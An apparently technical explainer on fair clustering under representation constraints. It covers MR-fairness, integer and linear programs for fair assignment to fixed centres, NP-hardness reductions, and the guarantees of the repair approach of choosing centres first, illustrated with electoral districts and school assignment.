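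Overlapping groups can also lower the parity target without justification. If the analyst counts men and women as groups alongside the two racial groups, |𝒢| rises to four and the parity target at k = 10 falls from 5 to ⌊10/4⌋ = 2, even though one cluster can have both a majority of women and a majority of Black members. The simplest remedy is to apply the formula to each feature separately, which restores the target of 5.

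### Cluster sizes decide whether parity is possible

The 92% and 8% groups match the shares of white and Black voters in a dataset that Lawless and Günlük used in their experiments, the records of 49,190 voters in Brunswick County, North Carolina. Each point is a voter's latitude and longitude.

In one set of experiments they required every cluster to have at least 80% of an equal share of the points, which for k = 10 means at least 0.8 × n/10 = 0.08n. A majority in the smallest permitted cluster then takes 0.51 × 0.08n = 0.0408n Black voters. Parity asks for five such clusters, so it needs

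$$5 \times 0.51 \times 0.08n = 0.204n$$

The data contain 0.08n Black voters, slightly fewer than the 0.0816n that even two clusters would need. The MiniReL algorithm reported that no solution existed for any k from 2 to 14, because the requirement always exceeds the number of Black voters available. It is 0.204n for every even k and at least 0.136n for odd k, where rounding lowers the target.

Without the size rule, parity is easy to meet because the only other condition is that no cluster is empty. Five clusters of one Black voter each would satisfy parity but defeat its purpose, since a single-member cluster is hardly more useful than an empty one.

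An algorithm that minimises distances need not choose clusters that small, but the cluster sizes must still be very unequal. The main experiments used a sample of 10,000 records, about 800 of which would belong to Black voters. Five clusters in which they hold 51% can contain at most 800/0.51 ≈ 1,570 people in total, or about 314 each. The other five must then average nearly 1,700. If each cluster elected one committee member, a vote in the small clusters would carry more than five times the weight of a vote in the large ones. For k = 10, parity is impossible under any rule that requires every cluster to hold more than about 31% of an equal share.

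Parity is therefore hard to defend for elections, where seats should represent similar numbers of people. It is easier to defend for a music service that wants as many playlists in one language as in another, because playlists can differ in length without harming anyone. Proportional targets don't conflict with cluster size in this way. In equal clusters with a threshold alpha above one half, a group needs at most a fraction alpha of its members to meet its proportional target, so it always has enough people, apart from rounding.

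### Spreading and concentrating the same people

With the 300 minority voters and ten districts of 100 from the start, the two aims lead to quite different plans.

| Plan | Minority voters per district | Lowest minority share | Minority majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 30 in all ten | 30% | 0 |
| Meet the proportional target | 51 in three, 21 in seven | 21% | 3 |
| Win as many as possible | 51 in five, 9 in five | 9% | 5 |
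| Pack into three districts | 100 in three, 0 in seven | 0% | 3 |

Spreading the group's voters evenly across districts makes their lowest share in any district as high as possible, but gives them no majorities. Each additional majority takes voters from the other districts and reduces the lowest share by more than the previous one did. The first majority lowers it from 30% to 27%, and the fifth lowers it from 16% to 9%.

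The packed plan and the proportional plan both satisfy MR-fairness with a single threshold, since each gives the minority a majority in three districts. But the packed plan puts all 300 minority voters in those three districts and leaves none in the other seven. An analyst who objects to packing can add a lower threshold for the same group. The definition allows overlapping groups with different thresholds, so the minority can be listed twice, with a threshold of 51% in three clusters and 20% in all ten. This takes 3 × 51 + 7 × 20 = 293 minority voters, so 300 are enough.

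Which plan is best depends on how the benefit to the group changes with its share of a cluster. When all clusters have the same size, the group's shares add up to the same total, here 10 × 0.3 = 3, and the plans differ only in how they divide it. If each additional member brings less benefit than the one before, an even spread gives the largest total benefit. For example, if the benefit in a cluster is the square root of the group's share, the even spread scores 10 × √0.3 ≈ 5.5, the plan with five majorities about 5.1, and the packed plan 3. If the benefit is proportional to the share, all the plans score the same. If the benefit is 1 for a majority and 0 otherwise, the even spread scores 0 and the plan with five majorities scores 5.

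School places plausibly belong to the square-root kind. In the example from Bercea and colleagues, a city wants to avoid schools with too many boys or too many girls. Adding the first few girls to a school of boys probably changes more than adding the last few to a school that already has many. Seats on a committee belong to the majority kind. Entertainment is less clear. Lawless and Günlük argue that listeners from a group benefit only when a large part of a channel or playlist appeals to them, which is reasonable but does not imply an obvious cut-off at 50%. The Canadian television quota does not need MR-fairness, because it applies to every channel and is therefore the every-cluster rule with a high threshold.

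### Districts on a map

Lawless and Günlük restrict their voting example to systems that don't require contiguous districts, although real electoral districts usually must be contiguous. Ordinary k-means assigns each voter to the nearest centre, which produces compact areas. An assignment that must create a minority majority sends some voters to more distant centres, so the resulting cluster may consist of scattered households with other clusters in between. Rules about group shares cannot ensure contiguity, because it depends on which points adjoin each other. According to Lawless and Günlük, methods that enforce contiguity generally need much more computation and do not transfer readily to machine learning.

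A district can be contiguous and still have a very strange shape. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) describes a Louisiana district that a federal court called "bizarre", a 250-mile diagonal strip that gathered Black neighbourhoods from Baton Rouge to Shreveport to form a Black majority.

On real electoral maps, spreading a group across districts can remove its influence. NPR's *How predominantly Black areas in 6 states have been split up* (2026) reports that Tennessee's Republican lawmakers divided the Memphis area, the core of the state's only majority-Black district, among three districts. The old district was 62% Black. One of the new districts is just under 33% Black, and the other two are below 30%. The shares in that part of the state became more even, a change favored by a rule that rewards spreading, but the number of majority-Black districts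 fell from one to none. Republicans in the six states have said that the new districts are about party advantage.

How much a group loses below 50% depends on how people vote. A group of 30% is powerless only if its members vote together and nearly everyone else votes against their candidate. Under the US Supreme Court's 1986 ruling in *Thornburg v. Gingles*, a minority that challenged a map had to show that it was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, that it was politically cohesive, and that the white majority usually voted as a bloc to defeat its candidates. Where voting is less polarised, a smaller share can be enough to compete. Before its 2025 redrawing, North Carolina's 1st District was about 42% Black, and NPR describes it as competitive in that period. For elections, alpha = 0.51 is a rough default, and an analyst with voting data should use it to estimate the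 threshold.

Until 2026, a minority that met the *Gingles* conditions could sometimes use Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to make a state draw a majority-minority district, in which the minority has a voting majority. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on April 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state violates Section 2 only when the evidence strongly suggests that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race, and that challengers may not use race as a criterion in drawing their alternative maps. Schoenherr (2026) reports in *WashU Expert* that six Southern states then redrew their congressional maps and eliminated majority-minority districts. A clustering that sets beta_g for racial groups uses race as a criterion, so a challenger could not offer it as an alternative map.

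## Assigning points to fixed centres under representation constraints

In the fair assignment problem, the centres are fixed, and each point must be assigned to one of them so that the clustering objective is minimised subject to the representation constraints. Sometimes this is the whole task, as in Bercea and colleagues' example of a city reassigning pupils to its existing schools. It is also a step in many methods for the full clustering problem, where the centres must be chosen too.

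In the integer program, z_ik is the yes/no variable for sending point i to centre k. (As a subscript, k labels a single centre; elsewhere it is still the number of clusters.) Write D_ik for the cost of the pair, which is the distance for k-median and the squared distance for k-means. The every-cluster version is then

$$\min \sum_i \sum_k D_{ik}\, z_{ik}$$

$$\sum_k z_{ik} = 1 \quad \text{for every point } i$$

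$$\sum_{i \in X_g} z_{ik} \;-\; \alpha_g \sum_i z_{ik} \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ and centre } k$$

$$z_{ik} \in \{0,1\}$$

The second line assigns every point to exactly one centre. In the third, the first sum counts the members of group g in cluster k and the second counts all points in the cluster. With 10,000 points, ten centres and two groups, the program has 100,000 variables and 10,000 one-centre equations, but only 20 share constraints. Without those 20, an optimal solution would assign each point to its nearest centre.

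### Why a share becomes a linear constraint

A group's share of a cluster is one sum of variables divided by another, which a linear program can't contain. But a cluster's size is never negative, so multiplying both sides of "share ≥ alpha_g" by the size preserves the inequality. This gives a linear constraint that the weighted sum behind the earlier scores must be at least zero.

This works only because alpha_g is a fixed number. Suppose the analyst caps the clustering cost and wants the shares to come as close to their bounds as the cap permits. Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2021) study this version in *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost*, partly because US law on disparate impact lets an organisation defend an uneven outcome as a business necessity. The constraint now multiplies two unknowns, the permitted shortfall and the cluster's size, so it is no longer linear. Their algorithm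 searches for the smallest shortfall that works, using a linear program to check each fixed value it tries.

Other share rules fit the same form with different weights. A maximum share reverses the inequality. A target balance t requires each group's count in a cluster to be at least t times every other group's count, so three groups need six constraints per cluster.

Group membership can be uncertain. Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Fair Clustering*, note that a US bank may not be allowed to store its customers' sensitive attributes and may have to estimate them. Each customer then counts towards a group in proportion to the estimated probability of belonging to it, and the group's expected share of each cluster must meet the bounds. The same method can keep the average age in each cluster within limits.

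The k-center version minimises the largest distance between a point and its assigned centre, rather than a sum. The method fixes a trial radius, sets z_ik to 0 for every pair further apart than that, and checks whether any fair assignment remains. The smallest radius that works must be one of the point-to-centre distances, so a binary search over the sorted distances finds it. With 10,000 points and ten centres, that takes about 17 trials.

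### Six points on a line

Suppose there are red points at 0, 1 and 2, blue points at 9, 10 and 11, and centres at 1 and 10. Each colour must make up at least a third of each cluster, and the cost of assigning a point to a centre is the squared distance between them.

Assigning each point to its nearest centre gives an objective value of 4, with 1 + 0 + 1 from the reds and the same from the blues, but it separates the colours completely. The constraint for red at the centre at 10 fails because its left side is 0 − ⅓ · 3 = −1. The constraint for blue at the centre at 1 also fails.

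Moving the red point at 2 to the far centre increases its squared distance to its assigned centre by 63, from 1 to 64. The increase is 81 for the point at 1 and 99 for the point at 0. The blue points have the same three increases, with the smallest for the point at 9.

| Points that change centre | Cluster at 1 | Cluster at 10 | Lowest share of either colour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 red | 3 blue | 0% | 4 |
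| 2 | 2 red | 1 red, 3 blue | 0% | 67 |
| 2 and 9 | 2 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 2 blue | 33% | 130 |
| 2, 9 and 10 | 2 red, 2 blue | 1 red, 1 blue | 50% | 211 |
| 9, 10 and 11 | 3 red, 3 blue | empty | 50% | 247 |

The optimal fair assignment swaps the points at 2 and 9 and has an objective value of 130. Moving only one point, or two points of the same colour, does not satisfy the constraints. Moving three points increases the objective by at least 207.

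The centres are no longer the means of their clusters, {0, 1, 9} and {2, 10, 11}. Moving them to the means, 3⅓ and 7⅔, lowers the cost to 97⅓. Solving the assignment again with these centres gives the same clusters, because swapping 2 and 9 still adds the least to the cost, 30⅓ for each point. For these six points, 97⅓ is also the lowest cost of any fair clustering into two clusters.

### What replaces the nearest-centre rule

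Without share constraints, each point's contribution to the objective depends only on its own centre, so each point can be assigned separately. With share constraints, the assignments depend on one another. The red point at 2 is much closer to the centre at 1, and it moves to the other cluster only because that cluster needs a red point and moving this one adds the least to the objective.

A version of the nearest-centre rule still works in the linear relaxation, where points may be split. In the example, we can subtract a bonus of 70 from the cost of sending a red point to the centre at 10, and the same from the cost of sending a blue point to the centre at 1, then send each point to the centre with the lower adjusted cost. The red point at 2 changes centre because moving it adds 63 to the original cost, which is less than the bonus. The red point at 1 stays because moving it would add 81.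 Any bonus between 63 and 81 produces the fair assignment. By linear programming theory, suitable bonuses, one for each group at each centre, exist whenever the relaxation has a solution.

Bonuses can't determine where a point goes when it costs the same at either centre, though. If the minimum in the example rises from a third to 40%, the relaxation sends the whole point at 2 and a fifth of the point at 1 to the far centre, and does the same on the blue side. The cost is 162.4, and the bonus is exactly 81, which makes the points at 1 and 10 cost the same at either centre. Without splitting, no division into three and three reaches 40%, so the cheapest assignment is the one in the table that costs 211. It remains the cheapest unsplit assignment for every minimum above a third and up to a half, so raising alpha even slightly above a third increases the cost from 130 to 211.

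### The extra variables for MR-fairness

Because MR-fairness leaves open which beta_g clusters represent group g, the program needs a second set of yes/no variables. Let y_gk equal 1 if cluster k is one of those that must represent group g, and 0 if not. The share constraint becomes

$$\sum_{i \in X_g} z_{ik} + M\,(1-y_{gk}) \;\ge\; \alpha_g \sum_i z_{ik}$$

and a count enforces the target:

$$\sum_k y_{gk} \ge \beta_g, \qquad y_{gk} \in \{0,1\}$$

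M is a large constant. When y_gk is 1, the term with M disappears and the ordinary constraint applies. When y_gk is 0, M makes the left side large enough that the inequality holds whoever is in the cluster. The worst case is a cluster that contains everyone outside group g and nobody in it, so M = alpha_g(n − |X_g|) suffices. The program still requires every cluster to be non-empty.

In the six-point example, red already fills one cluster and blue the other, so the nearest-centre assignment meets a target of one cluster per colour at a cost of 4. A target of two clusters per colour is the every-cluster rule, so the cost is again 130.

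Big-M constraints are hard for solvers to handle because the relaxation allows y_gk to be a fraction. In the earlier example, 1,000 voters, 300 of them from the minority, are divided into ten districts of 100, and the minority must reach a threshold of 51% in at least five districts. M is 0.51 × 700 = 357. Setting y_gk to 0.5 in all ten districts meets the target, since the values add up to five. Each constraint then allows a shortfall of 178.5 voters. A district with no minority voters is only 51 short, so it satisfies the constraint, and the relaxation doesn't enforce any representation.

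A smaller M tightens the constraint. If no district may exceed 100 voters, M can drop to 51, and a district of 100 must then contain at least 51 · y_gk minority voters. Across the ten districts, the constraints require 255 minority voters, as many as five majorities need. But an even spread of 30 minority voters per district still satisfies them, with y_gk at about 0.59 everywhere, although the minority has no majority in any district.

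This slows the solver down. Integer-programming software generally solves the relaxation, picks a variable with a fractional value, and creates two copies of the problem, with the variable set to 0 in one and 1 in the other. It repeats this with each copy and discards any copy whose relaxed objective value exceeds that of the best integer solution found so far. When the relaxation barely enforces the fairness rule, its objective values are far too low and few copies can be discarded. Once the y_gk are fixed, the M terms vanish, leaving the every-cluster program with some of its share constraints removed.

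### When no assignment exists

The centres' positions enter the program only through the costs D_ik. The constraints depend on group memberships, thresholds, targets and size limits, not on distances. So if no assignment satisfies the constraints for one set of centres, none does for any other set, and no fair clustering with those settings exists.

This is why MiniReL, the algorithm for MR-fairness, could rule out parity for the Brunswick County voters without trying other centres. Each proof took less than 30 seconds. Without such a proof, an analyst whose program keeps failing can't tell whether the requirement is impossible or the starting point was badly chosen.

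The argument fails if the constraints involve distances. If they include a trial radius for k-center or a cap on the total cost, infeasibility shows only that these particular centres can't meet the limit.

Feasibility doesn't depend on distances, only on how many people of each type are in each cluster. Two women of the same race, for example, are interchangeable. For two disjoint groups and ten clusters, an analyst can check whether a requirement is possible using 20 whole-number variables, plus the y_gk for MR-fairness, before computing any distances.

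### Why the MR version is NP-hard

Fair clustering with free centres is NP-hard because, as Mantuano and colleagues note for k-means, it contains the ordinary problem as a special case. This argument does not apply to fixed centres, where the ordinary problem is easy, so any difficulty must come from the share constraints.

The proofs reduce from exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-hard problem. Given a set of elements and a list of triples, the task is to decide whether some of the triples together contain every element exactly once. In Bercea and colleagues' example, the elements are a to f and the triples are A = {a, b, c}, B = {b, c, d} and C = {d, e, f}, so A and C form an exact cover.

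This becomes an MR-fair assignment problem if we make one point for each element and each triple, and put a centre on every triple point. An element is at distance 1 from the triples that contain it and at least 3 from the others. Elements and triples are the two groups, and the threshold is 75%. With six elements and three triples, the elements must make up at least 75% of the points in each of two clusters, and the triples must do so in one cluster.

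Each element is at least 1 away from every centre, so the six elements cost at least 6 in total. If the cost is exactly 6, every element is assigned to a triple that contains it and every triple point stays at its own centre. Each cluster then has one triple point, which makes up 75% of the cluster only if the cluster has no elements, since a single element lowers its share to 50%. To meet the representation constraint, one centre must therefore receive no elements, and the other two share all six. Each can take only the three elements in its triple, so the two triples form an exact cover.

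With 3q elements, the cost is 3q if an exact cover exists and higher if not. A fast algorithm for MR-fair assignment would therefore solve exact cover quickly.

A second reduction shows that the problem stays NP-hard even when the y_gk are fixed, so that which clusters represent which group is already decided. The reduction is from 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "p or q or not r".

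1. Make two points for each variable, one for p and one for "not p", and open two clusters.
2. Make each such pair a group that must be represented in both clusters.
3. Make the three points named in each clause a group that must be represented in the first cluster.
4. Set alpha to 1/(2n). There are only 2n points, so one member is enough to represent a group.

Each pair must now have one point in each cluster. If we treat the points in the first cluster as the true statements, every clause is true because it has a point in that cluster, so any valid assignment gives a solution to 3-SAT. This argument doesn't use distances, so it is NP-hard to find any assignment that meets the constraints, however far the points are from their centres.

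The construction needs many overlapping groups, one for each variable and one for each clause, so it does not show that assignment with fixed y_gk is hard for two sexes and three age bands. But it extends to the every-cluster rule with no empty clusters. If each clause group must appear in both clusters, every clause needs at least one true and one false member, and that variant of 3-SAT is also NP-hard.

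### Which every-cluster problems are hard

For the every-cluster rule, two groups that don't overlap are enough. Bercea and colleagues proved this for k-center with one red point to every three blue points in each cluster. They start from the same elements and triples, with the elements as blue points. Each triple has a red point with a centre on it and three blue helper points linked only to it. They add one extra red point for every three elements, linked to all the triples. Linked points are at distance 1. The example with six elements has 20 points, five of them red.

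Suppose every point is assigned to a centre less than 3 away. The helpers must then stay at their own centres, so each cluster starts with three blue points and gains at most three elements. The 1:3 ratio makes the number of blue points a multiple of three, so a centre receives either none of its elements or all three. The centres that receive all three form an exact cover. The maximum assignment distance is therefore 1 if an exact cover exists and at least 3 if none does. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below 3.

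Esmaeili and colleagues (2021) showed that the same points also prove hardness for k-median and k-means. Every point that is not at a centre costs at least 1, so the total cost is at least n − k, which is 17 in the example. It equals n − k only if every point goes to a centre it is linked to, and then the counting argument applies again. Without the share requirements, sending each point to a nearest centre achieves this cost, so the shares alone make the instance hard.

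The instance requires every cluster to be exactly 25% red and 75% blue. Because red makes up 25% of the whole data, requiring at least 25% red in every cluster forces this exact split. A minimum share for one group is therefore enough to make fair assignment NP-hard.

Loosening the bounds slightly doesn't make the problem easier. In this instance, a cluster at the lowest possible cost has between three and six blue points and at least one red. The red shares closest to 25% without hitting it are 20% (one of five) and 28.6% (two of seven), so a rule that red must make up between 22% and 28% allows the same clusters as the exact rule. Esmaeili and colleagues prove a more general limit for their capped-cost version. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can stay within the cap and keep every share within 1/(8L) of its bounds, where L is the size of the smallest cluster the cap allows. In a cluster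 of L people, that is an eighth of a person. The limit therefore rules out exact shares in the worst case, but it doesn't rule out an algorithm that is off by one person per cluster.

*Welfare-Centric Clustering* (2025) considers softer goals, giving each group a cost that combines its members' average distance with how far the group's shares are from their targets. It minimises either the worst-off group's cost or the sum of costs over groups, and uses a construction like the 20-point instance to prove that assignment to given centres remains NP-hard for both goals.

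Fair assignment is easy when the two groups are the same size and every cluster must be exactly half red and half blue, because it is then a minimum-cost flow problem. Each red point sends one unit of flow to a centre, which sends it on to a blue point. The flow into a centre equals the flow out, so each centre is assigned equal numbers of red and blue points.

The problem is also solvable in polynomial time when both the number of clusters and the number of types of people are fixed. An algorithm can try every possible table of how many people of each type each cluster gets and, for each table, solve a flow problem like the one with pupils and school places. This is far too slow to use, but it explains why the exact-cover reductions need many clusters and the 3-SAT reduction needs many groups.

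Chierichetti and colleagues proved earlier that finding an optimal k-median clustering with a balance of at least 1/t is NP-hard for every integer t ≥ 3 when the centres are not fixed. This doesn't show that assigning points to fixed centres is also hard, since the difficulty could come from choosing the centres.

### How hard it is in practice

All these proofs rely on distances designed to encode a puzzle, and distances between customer records rarely have that structure. In experiments with tens of thousands of points, MiniReL solved the full MR-fair assignment problem to optimality in reasonable time. Mantuano and colleagues, who use a target balance and have no y_gk to choose, solve their assignment step as an integer program for datasets of up to 100,000 points.

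Although the program has 100,000 variables, the z_ik don't need to be constrained to integers. Once the number of people of each type in each cluster is an integer, the remaining flow problem always has an optimal solution in integers. For two groups and ten clusters, the solver therefore only has to search over 20 counts.

Dropping the whole-number requirement altogether allows points to be split between centres and leaves a linear program, which is even easier to solve. Esmaeili and colleagues (2020) clustered 100,000 points into five clusters on a laptop in under four minutes, including the step that assigns each split point to a single cluster.

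When the centres are fixed, allowing points to be split between clusters makes fair assignment solvable in polynomial time. But Cheng and colleagues prove that if the algorithm must also choose the centres, no polynomial-time algorithm for fair k-means can guarantee an approximation factor of 3 − ε for any constant ε > 0 unless P = NP, even if it may split every point.

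## Choosing the centres first and repairing the assignment afterwards

The simplest way to choose centres for a fair clustering is to ignore the groups while choosing them. Bera and colleagues do this in two steps:

1. Run any ordinary clustering algorithm on the points and keep the centres it returns.
2. Discard the algorithm's assignment and solve fair assignment to the kept centres.

An organisation can therefore keep using its existing clustering algorithm. The procedure is also fast. On a MacBook Air, Bera and colleagues clustered 500,000 records from the 1990 US census with k = 3 in just under 30 minutes. Their second step solves the linear relaxation, which can split a point between clusters, and then assigns each point to a single cluster. This rounding can leave a group a few people outside its bounds in a cluster.

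Step 1 may choose centres that are poorly placed for any fair clustering. Bera and colleagues proved that, under the every-cluster rule and with k as an upper limit on the number of clusters, using these centres raises the clustering objective by at most a constant factor.

### Why the repair costs only a constant factor

The fair optimum is the clustering with the lowest objective value among those that meet the share bounds. The algorithm never computes it, and the proof relies only on its existence. The proof assigns each point to the chosen centre nearest to the point's centre in the fair optimum.

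Points that share a centre in the fair optimum all move to the same kept centre. Each new cluster is a union of whole clusters from the fair optimum, so by the merging property it also meets the bounds. If a kept centre is not the nearest kept centre to any of the optimum's centres, it receives no points, which the rule allows.

It remains to bound how far each point travels. For a point j, let o be its centre in the fair optimum, s its centre in the ordinary clustering, and t the kept centre nearest to o. Then

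$$d(j,t) \;\le\; d(j,o) + d(o,t) \;\le\; d(j,o) + d(o,s) \;\le\; 2\,d(j,o) + d(j,s)$$

The first and last steps use the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The middle step holds because s is also a kept centre, so it can't be closer to o than t is. (One line of the published proof has the two distances the wrong way round, but its conclusion is correct.)

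For k-median, summing this bound over all points shows that the rerouted assignment costs at most the cost of the ordinary clustering plus twice the cost of the fair optimum. If the ordinary algorithm is a rho-approximation, its clustering costs at most rho times the ordinary optimum. The ordinary optimum costs no more than the fair optimum, since every fair clustering is also a clustering. The rerouted assignment therefore costs at most (rho + 2) times the fair optimum. Step 2 looks for the cheapest fair assignment to the same centres, so it does at least as well.

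In the earlier example of three red and three blue points on a line, the ordinary k-means centres are 1 and 10. The fair optimum has clusters {0, 1, 9} and {2, 10, 11}, with centres at 3⅓ and 7⅔. The nearest kept centre to 3⅓ is 1, and the nearest to 7⅔ is 10, so the rerouting sends the first cluster to 1 and the second to 10. The red point at 2 therefore travels 8, which is within the bound of 2 × 5⅔ + 1 = 12⅓. The integer program found the same assignment, which has a squared cost of 130, against 97⅓ for the fair optimum.

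### Squared distances

For k-means the factor is larger, because squaring the bound on each distance produces a cross term. Write a and b for a point's distances in the fair optimum and in the ordinary clustering, and A and B for the two total squared costs. Then

$$\sum (2a+b)^2 = 4A + 4\sum ab + B \;\le\; 4A + 4\sqrt{AB} + B = \left(2\sqrt{A}+\sqrt{B}\right)^2$$

where the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Since B is at most rho · A, the repaired clustering costs at most (2 + √rho)² times the fair optimum. Even with a perfect ordinary clustering (rho = 1), this is 9.

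Bera and colleagues also state the factor as rho + 2 for k-means. *Relax and Merge* (Song, Mo and colleagues, 2024) explains in a footnote that Bera and colleagues take the square root of the k-means cost. Their rho is then also a factor on the root, so the two statements agree. Adding 2 to a factor quoted for squared costs gives a bound that is too small. For rho = 6.357, the sum is 8.4, but the correct factor for squared costs is about 20.4.

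Both factors compare the result with the fair optimum. No such factor exists relative to the ordinary clustering. Suppose 100 red points lie at 0 and 100 blue points at 2, with k = 2, and every cluster must be half red. The ordinary clustering puts centres at 0 and 2, so its total squared distance is 0. The repair keeps those centres but must assign each red point to the same centre as a blue one. One point in each pair is then 2 units from its centre, and the total squared distance is 400. The fair optimum assigns every point to a centre at 1, for a total of 200. The price of fairness is infinite here, but the repaired clustering's total is only twice that of the fair optimum.

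### Starting from a fractional fair solution

Bercea and colleagues also keep the centres of an ordinary clustering, but they combine it with a second solution that they actually compute, by solving a linear program for the whole fair problem with every possible location as a candidate centre. The program can split a point between several centres and can open centres fractionally. The openings must add up to at most k, so with k = 2 it could half-open four centres. The solution's objective value F can't exceed that of the fair optimum.

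They then move everything assigned to a location to a nearby kept centre, the one that serves that location in the ordinary clustering. Each location's fractional cluster moves as a block, so the shares are preserved for the same reason as before. The centres are now whole but points are still split between them, so the last step assigns each point to a single centre.

The bounds below again use B for the cost of the ordinary clustering. The values of rho are the best guarantees for ordinary clustering available to Bercea and colleagues in 2018.

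| Objective | rho | Bera and colleagues' factor | Bercea and colleagues' bound | Bercea and colleagues' factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-center | 2 | 4 | F + B | 3 |
| k-median | 2.675 | 4.675 | 2F + B | 4.675 |
| k-means | 6.357 | 20.4 | 12F + 8B | 62.856 |

The k-center bound is better because a k-center centre is a data point, so the ordinary clustering already puts it within distance B of a kept centre. The same observation would improve Bera and colleagues' factor to 3. The k-means bound is worse mainly because of the analysis. Squared distances satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2. Bercea and colleagues apply this weaker inequality twice and lose another factor of 2 by restricting the centres to data points. Bera and colleagues apply the triangle inequality to plain distances and square only at the end.

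The large linear program takes a lot of computation to solve. With 10,000 points, all of them candidate centres, it has 100 million assignment variables, compared with 100,000 for ten fixed centres. Bera and colleagues solved a similar program only as a benchmark, and had to cut their datasets to between 600 and 1,000 points to do it. An analyst who wants only the guarantee can skip the large program, because the smaller one finds the lowest-cost fractional assignment to the kept centres, and the rerouted solution is one of those assignments. The large program adds F, a lower bound on the cost of any fair clustering of the data at hand.

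Makarychev makes the program smaller still. The algorithm moves every point to its nearest kept centre and discards its original position. The program then determines only how many members of each group to send from one centre to another. This takes k² variables per group, or 200 in total for ten centres and two groups, however many points there are. Discarding the original positions weakens the guarantee. For k-median, the same triangle inequality gives a bound of twice the fair optimum plus 3B, instead of plus B.

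When a city reassigns pupils to its existing schools, B is the total travel if each pupil attends the nearest school, which is the least any assignment can achieve. The k-median bound means that balancing the schools adds at most twice the total travel of the best balanced plan the city could make if it could also relocate the schools. Badly placed schools increase B but not the bound on the extra travel.

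### Four points that defeat the repair

Under MR-fairness, which lacks the merging property, the distance bound still holds for every point, but the rerouted assignment may no longer be fair. Lawless and Günlük show that the cost of the repair is then unbounded.

Their example has four points in the plane. A red point and a blue point lie at the origin, and two yellow points lie at (γ, 0) and (γ, ε). The points must form three non-empty clusters, and each colour must make up at least a fraction alpha of at least one cluster, where alpha is above 0.5.

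An ordinary clustering with k = 3 puts a centre at each of the three distinct locations, so every point is at distance zero from its centre. In the fair assignment, one of the three clusters must have two members. If their colours differ, each colour makes up only half of the cluster and neither is represented, which leaves two clusters to represent three colours. The pair must therefore be the two yellow points, and the only remaining choice is which cluster to assign to which of the three kept centres.

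| Centre at (0, 0) | Centre at (γ, 0) | Centre at (γ, ε) | Squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Both yellow | γ² + ε² |
| Red | Both yellow | Blue | γ² + 2ε² |
| Both yellow | Red | Blue | 4γ² + 2ε² |

Exchanging red and blue changes none of these costs, so the best repair costs γ² + ε². The fair optimum instead places two centres at the origin, one for red and one for blue, and the third at (γ, ε/2), halfway between the yellow points. Its cost is 2 · (ε/2)² = ε²/2. The ratio is

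$$\frac{\gamma^2+\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon^2/2} = 2\left(\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 + 2$$

With γ = 10 and ε = 1 it is 202, and with γ = 100 it is 20,002. It grows without limit as the yellow points move further away. The same four points work for k-median, where the repair has cost γ + ε and the optimum has cost ε.

The rerouting from the proof fails here because both of the optimum's centres at the origin have the same nearest kept centre. The red and blue clusters therefore merge into one that is half red and half blue, and neither colour is still represented in any cluster, although each was represented in one before.

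A better algorithm for ordinary clustering would not help, because the ordinary optimum has an objective value of zero. Any algorithm with a constant approximation factor rho must also achieve zero, so it returns the same three centres.

The failure also doesn't depend on having so few points. With 100 copies of each point and a threshold of 51%, red reaches the threshold at the origin if only four blue points leave, since 100 of 196 is just over 51%. Those four move to (γ, 0) and form a blue-majority cluster that can include three of the yellow points there. The other 97 yellow points move to (γ, ε). The repaired clustering has cost 4γ² + 97ε², and the fair optimum has cost 50ε². With γ = 10 and ε = 1, the ratio drops from 202 to about 10, but it still grows without limit as γ does.

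### When no cluster may be empty

The four-point example needs the rule against empty clusters, because an empty cluster would otherwise count as representing every group. Without the rule, the repair could assign both yellow points to one centre and leave the other empty, at a clustering cost of only ε².

Requiring exactly k non-empty clusters causes trouble even without MR-fairness. Suppose k is three and every cluster must be exactly half red and half blue. Two red and two blue points lie at 0 on a line, another red point at γ, and another blue point at γ + ε. The fair optimum makes two red–blue pairs at 0 and a third from the two distant points, for a total squared distance of ε²/2. The ordinary centres are at 0, γ and γ + ε, and each needs at least one red and one blue point. The best repair assigns a red–blue pair from 0 to the centre at γ and both distant points to the centre at γ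 + ε, for a total of 2γ² + ε². The guarantee for the every-cluster rule holds when k is an upper limit, as Bera and colleagues define it, but fails when the analyst insists on exactly k clusters.

A minimum cluster size raises the same difficulty. Arutyunova and Schmidt (2020), in *Achieving anonymity via weak lower bound constraints for k-median and k-means*, study this rule for publishing data, where each published centre should represent enough people to hide any individual. Merged clusters still meet the minimum size, so the rerouting works, but a kept centre that receives nobody has to close. Bera and colleagues handle this by trying every subset of the kept centres, which means solving 2^k assignment problems, or 1,024 for k = 10 and about a million for k = 20. The approximation factor is still rho + 2.

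Other constraints lack the merging property. *A Unified Framework for Clustering Constrained Data without Locality Property* (2018) covers chromatic clustering, where points of the same colour must go to different clusters. The repair also fails here on the four-point example. If both points at the origin are red and the distant ones are blue and green, one red point must be assigned to a centre at distance γ, while the optimal clustering again has an objective value of ε²/2.

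### When the centres have to move

When the centres can move, the recipe guarantees a clustering cost within a constant factor of the optimum under the every-cluster rule with k as an upper limit. That is enough for many uses, but the cost may still be much higher than necessary. Song and colleagues criticise the recipe for ignoring the groups when it chooses centres, and they obtained lower costs by taking the groups' shares into account in that choice.

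For MR-fairness and for exactly k clusters, there is no general guarantee, but the repair can still be good on a particular dataset. If each kept centre is the closest kept centre to exactly one centre of the fair optimum, the rerouting merges nothing and the factor of rho + 2 applies. An analyst can't check this because the fair optimum is unknown, but can compare the repair's cost with that of the ordinary optimum. No fair clustering has a lower cost than the ordinary optimum, so a repair whose cost is 6% above the ordinary optimum is at most 6% above the fair optimum, whatever the constraint.

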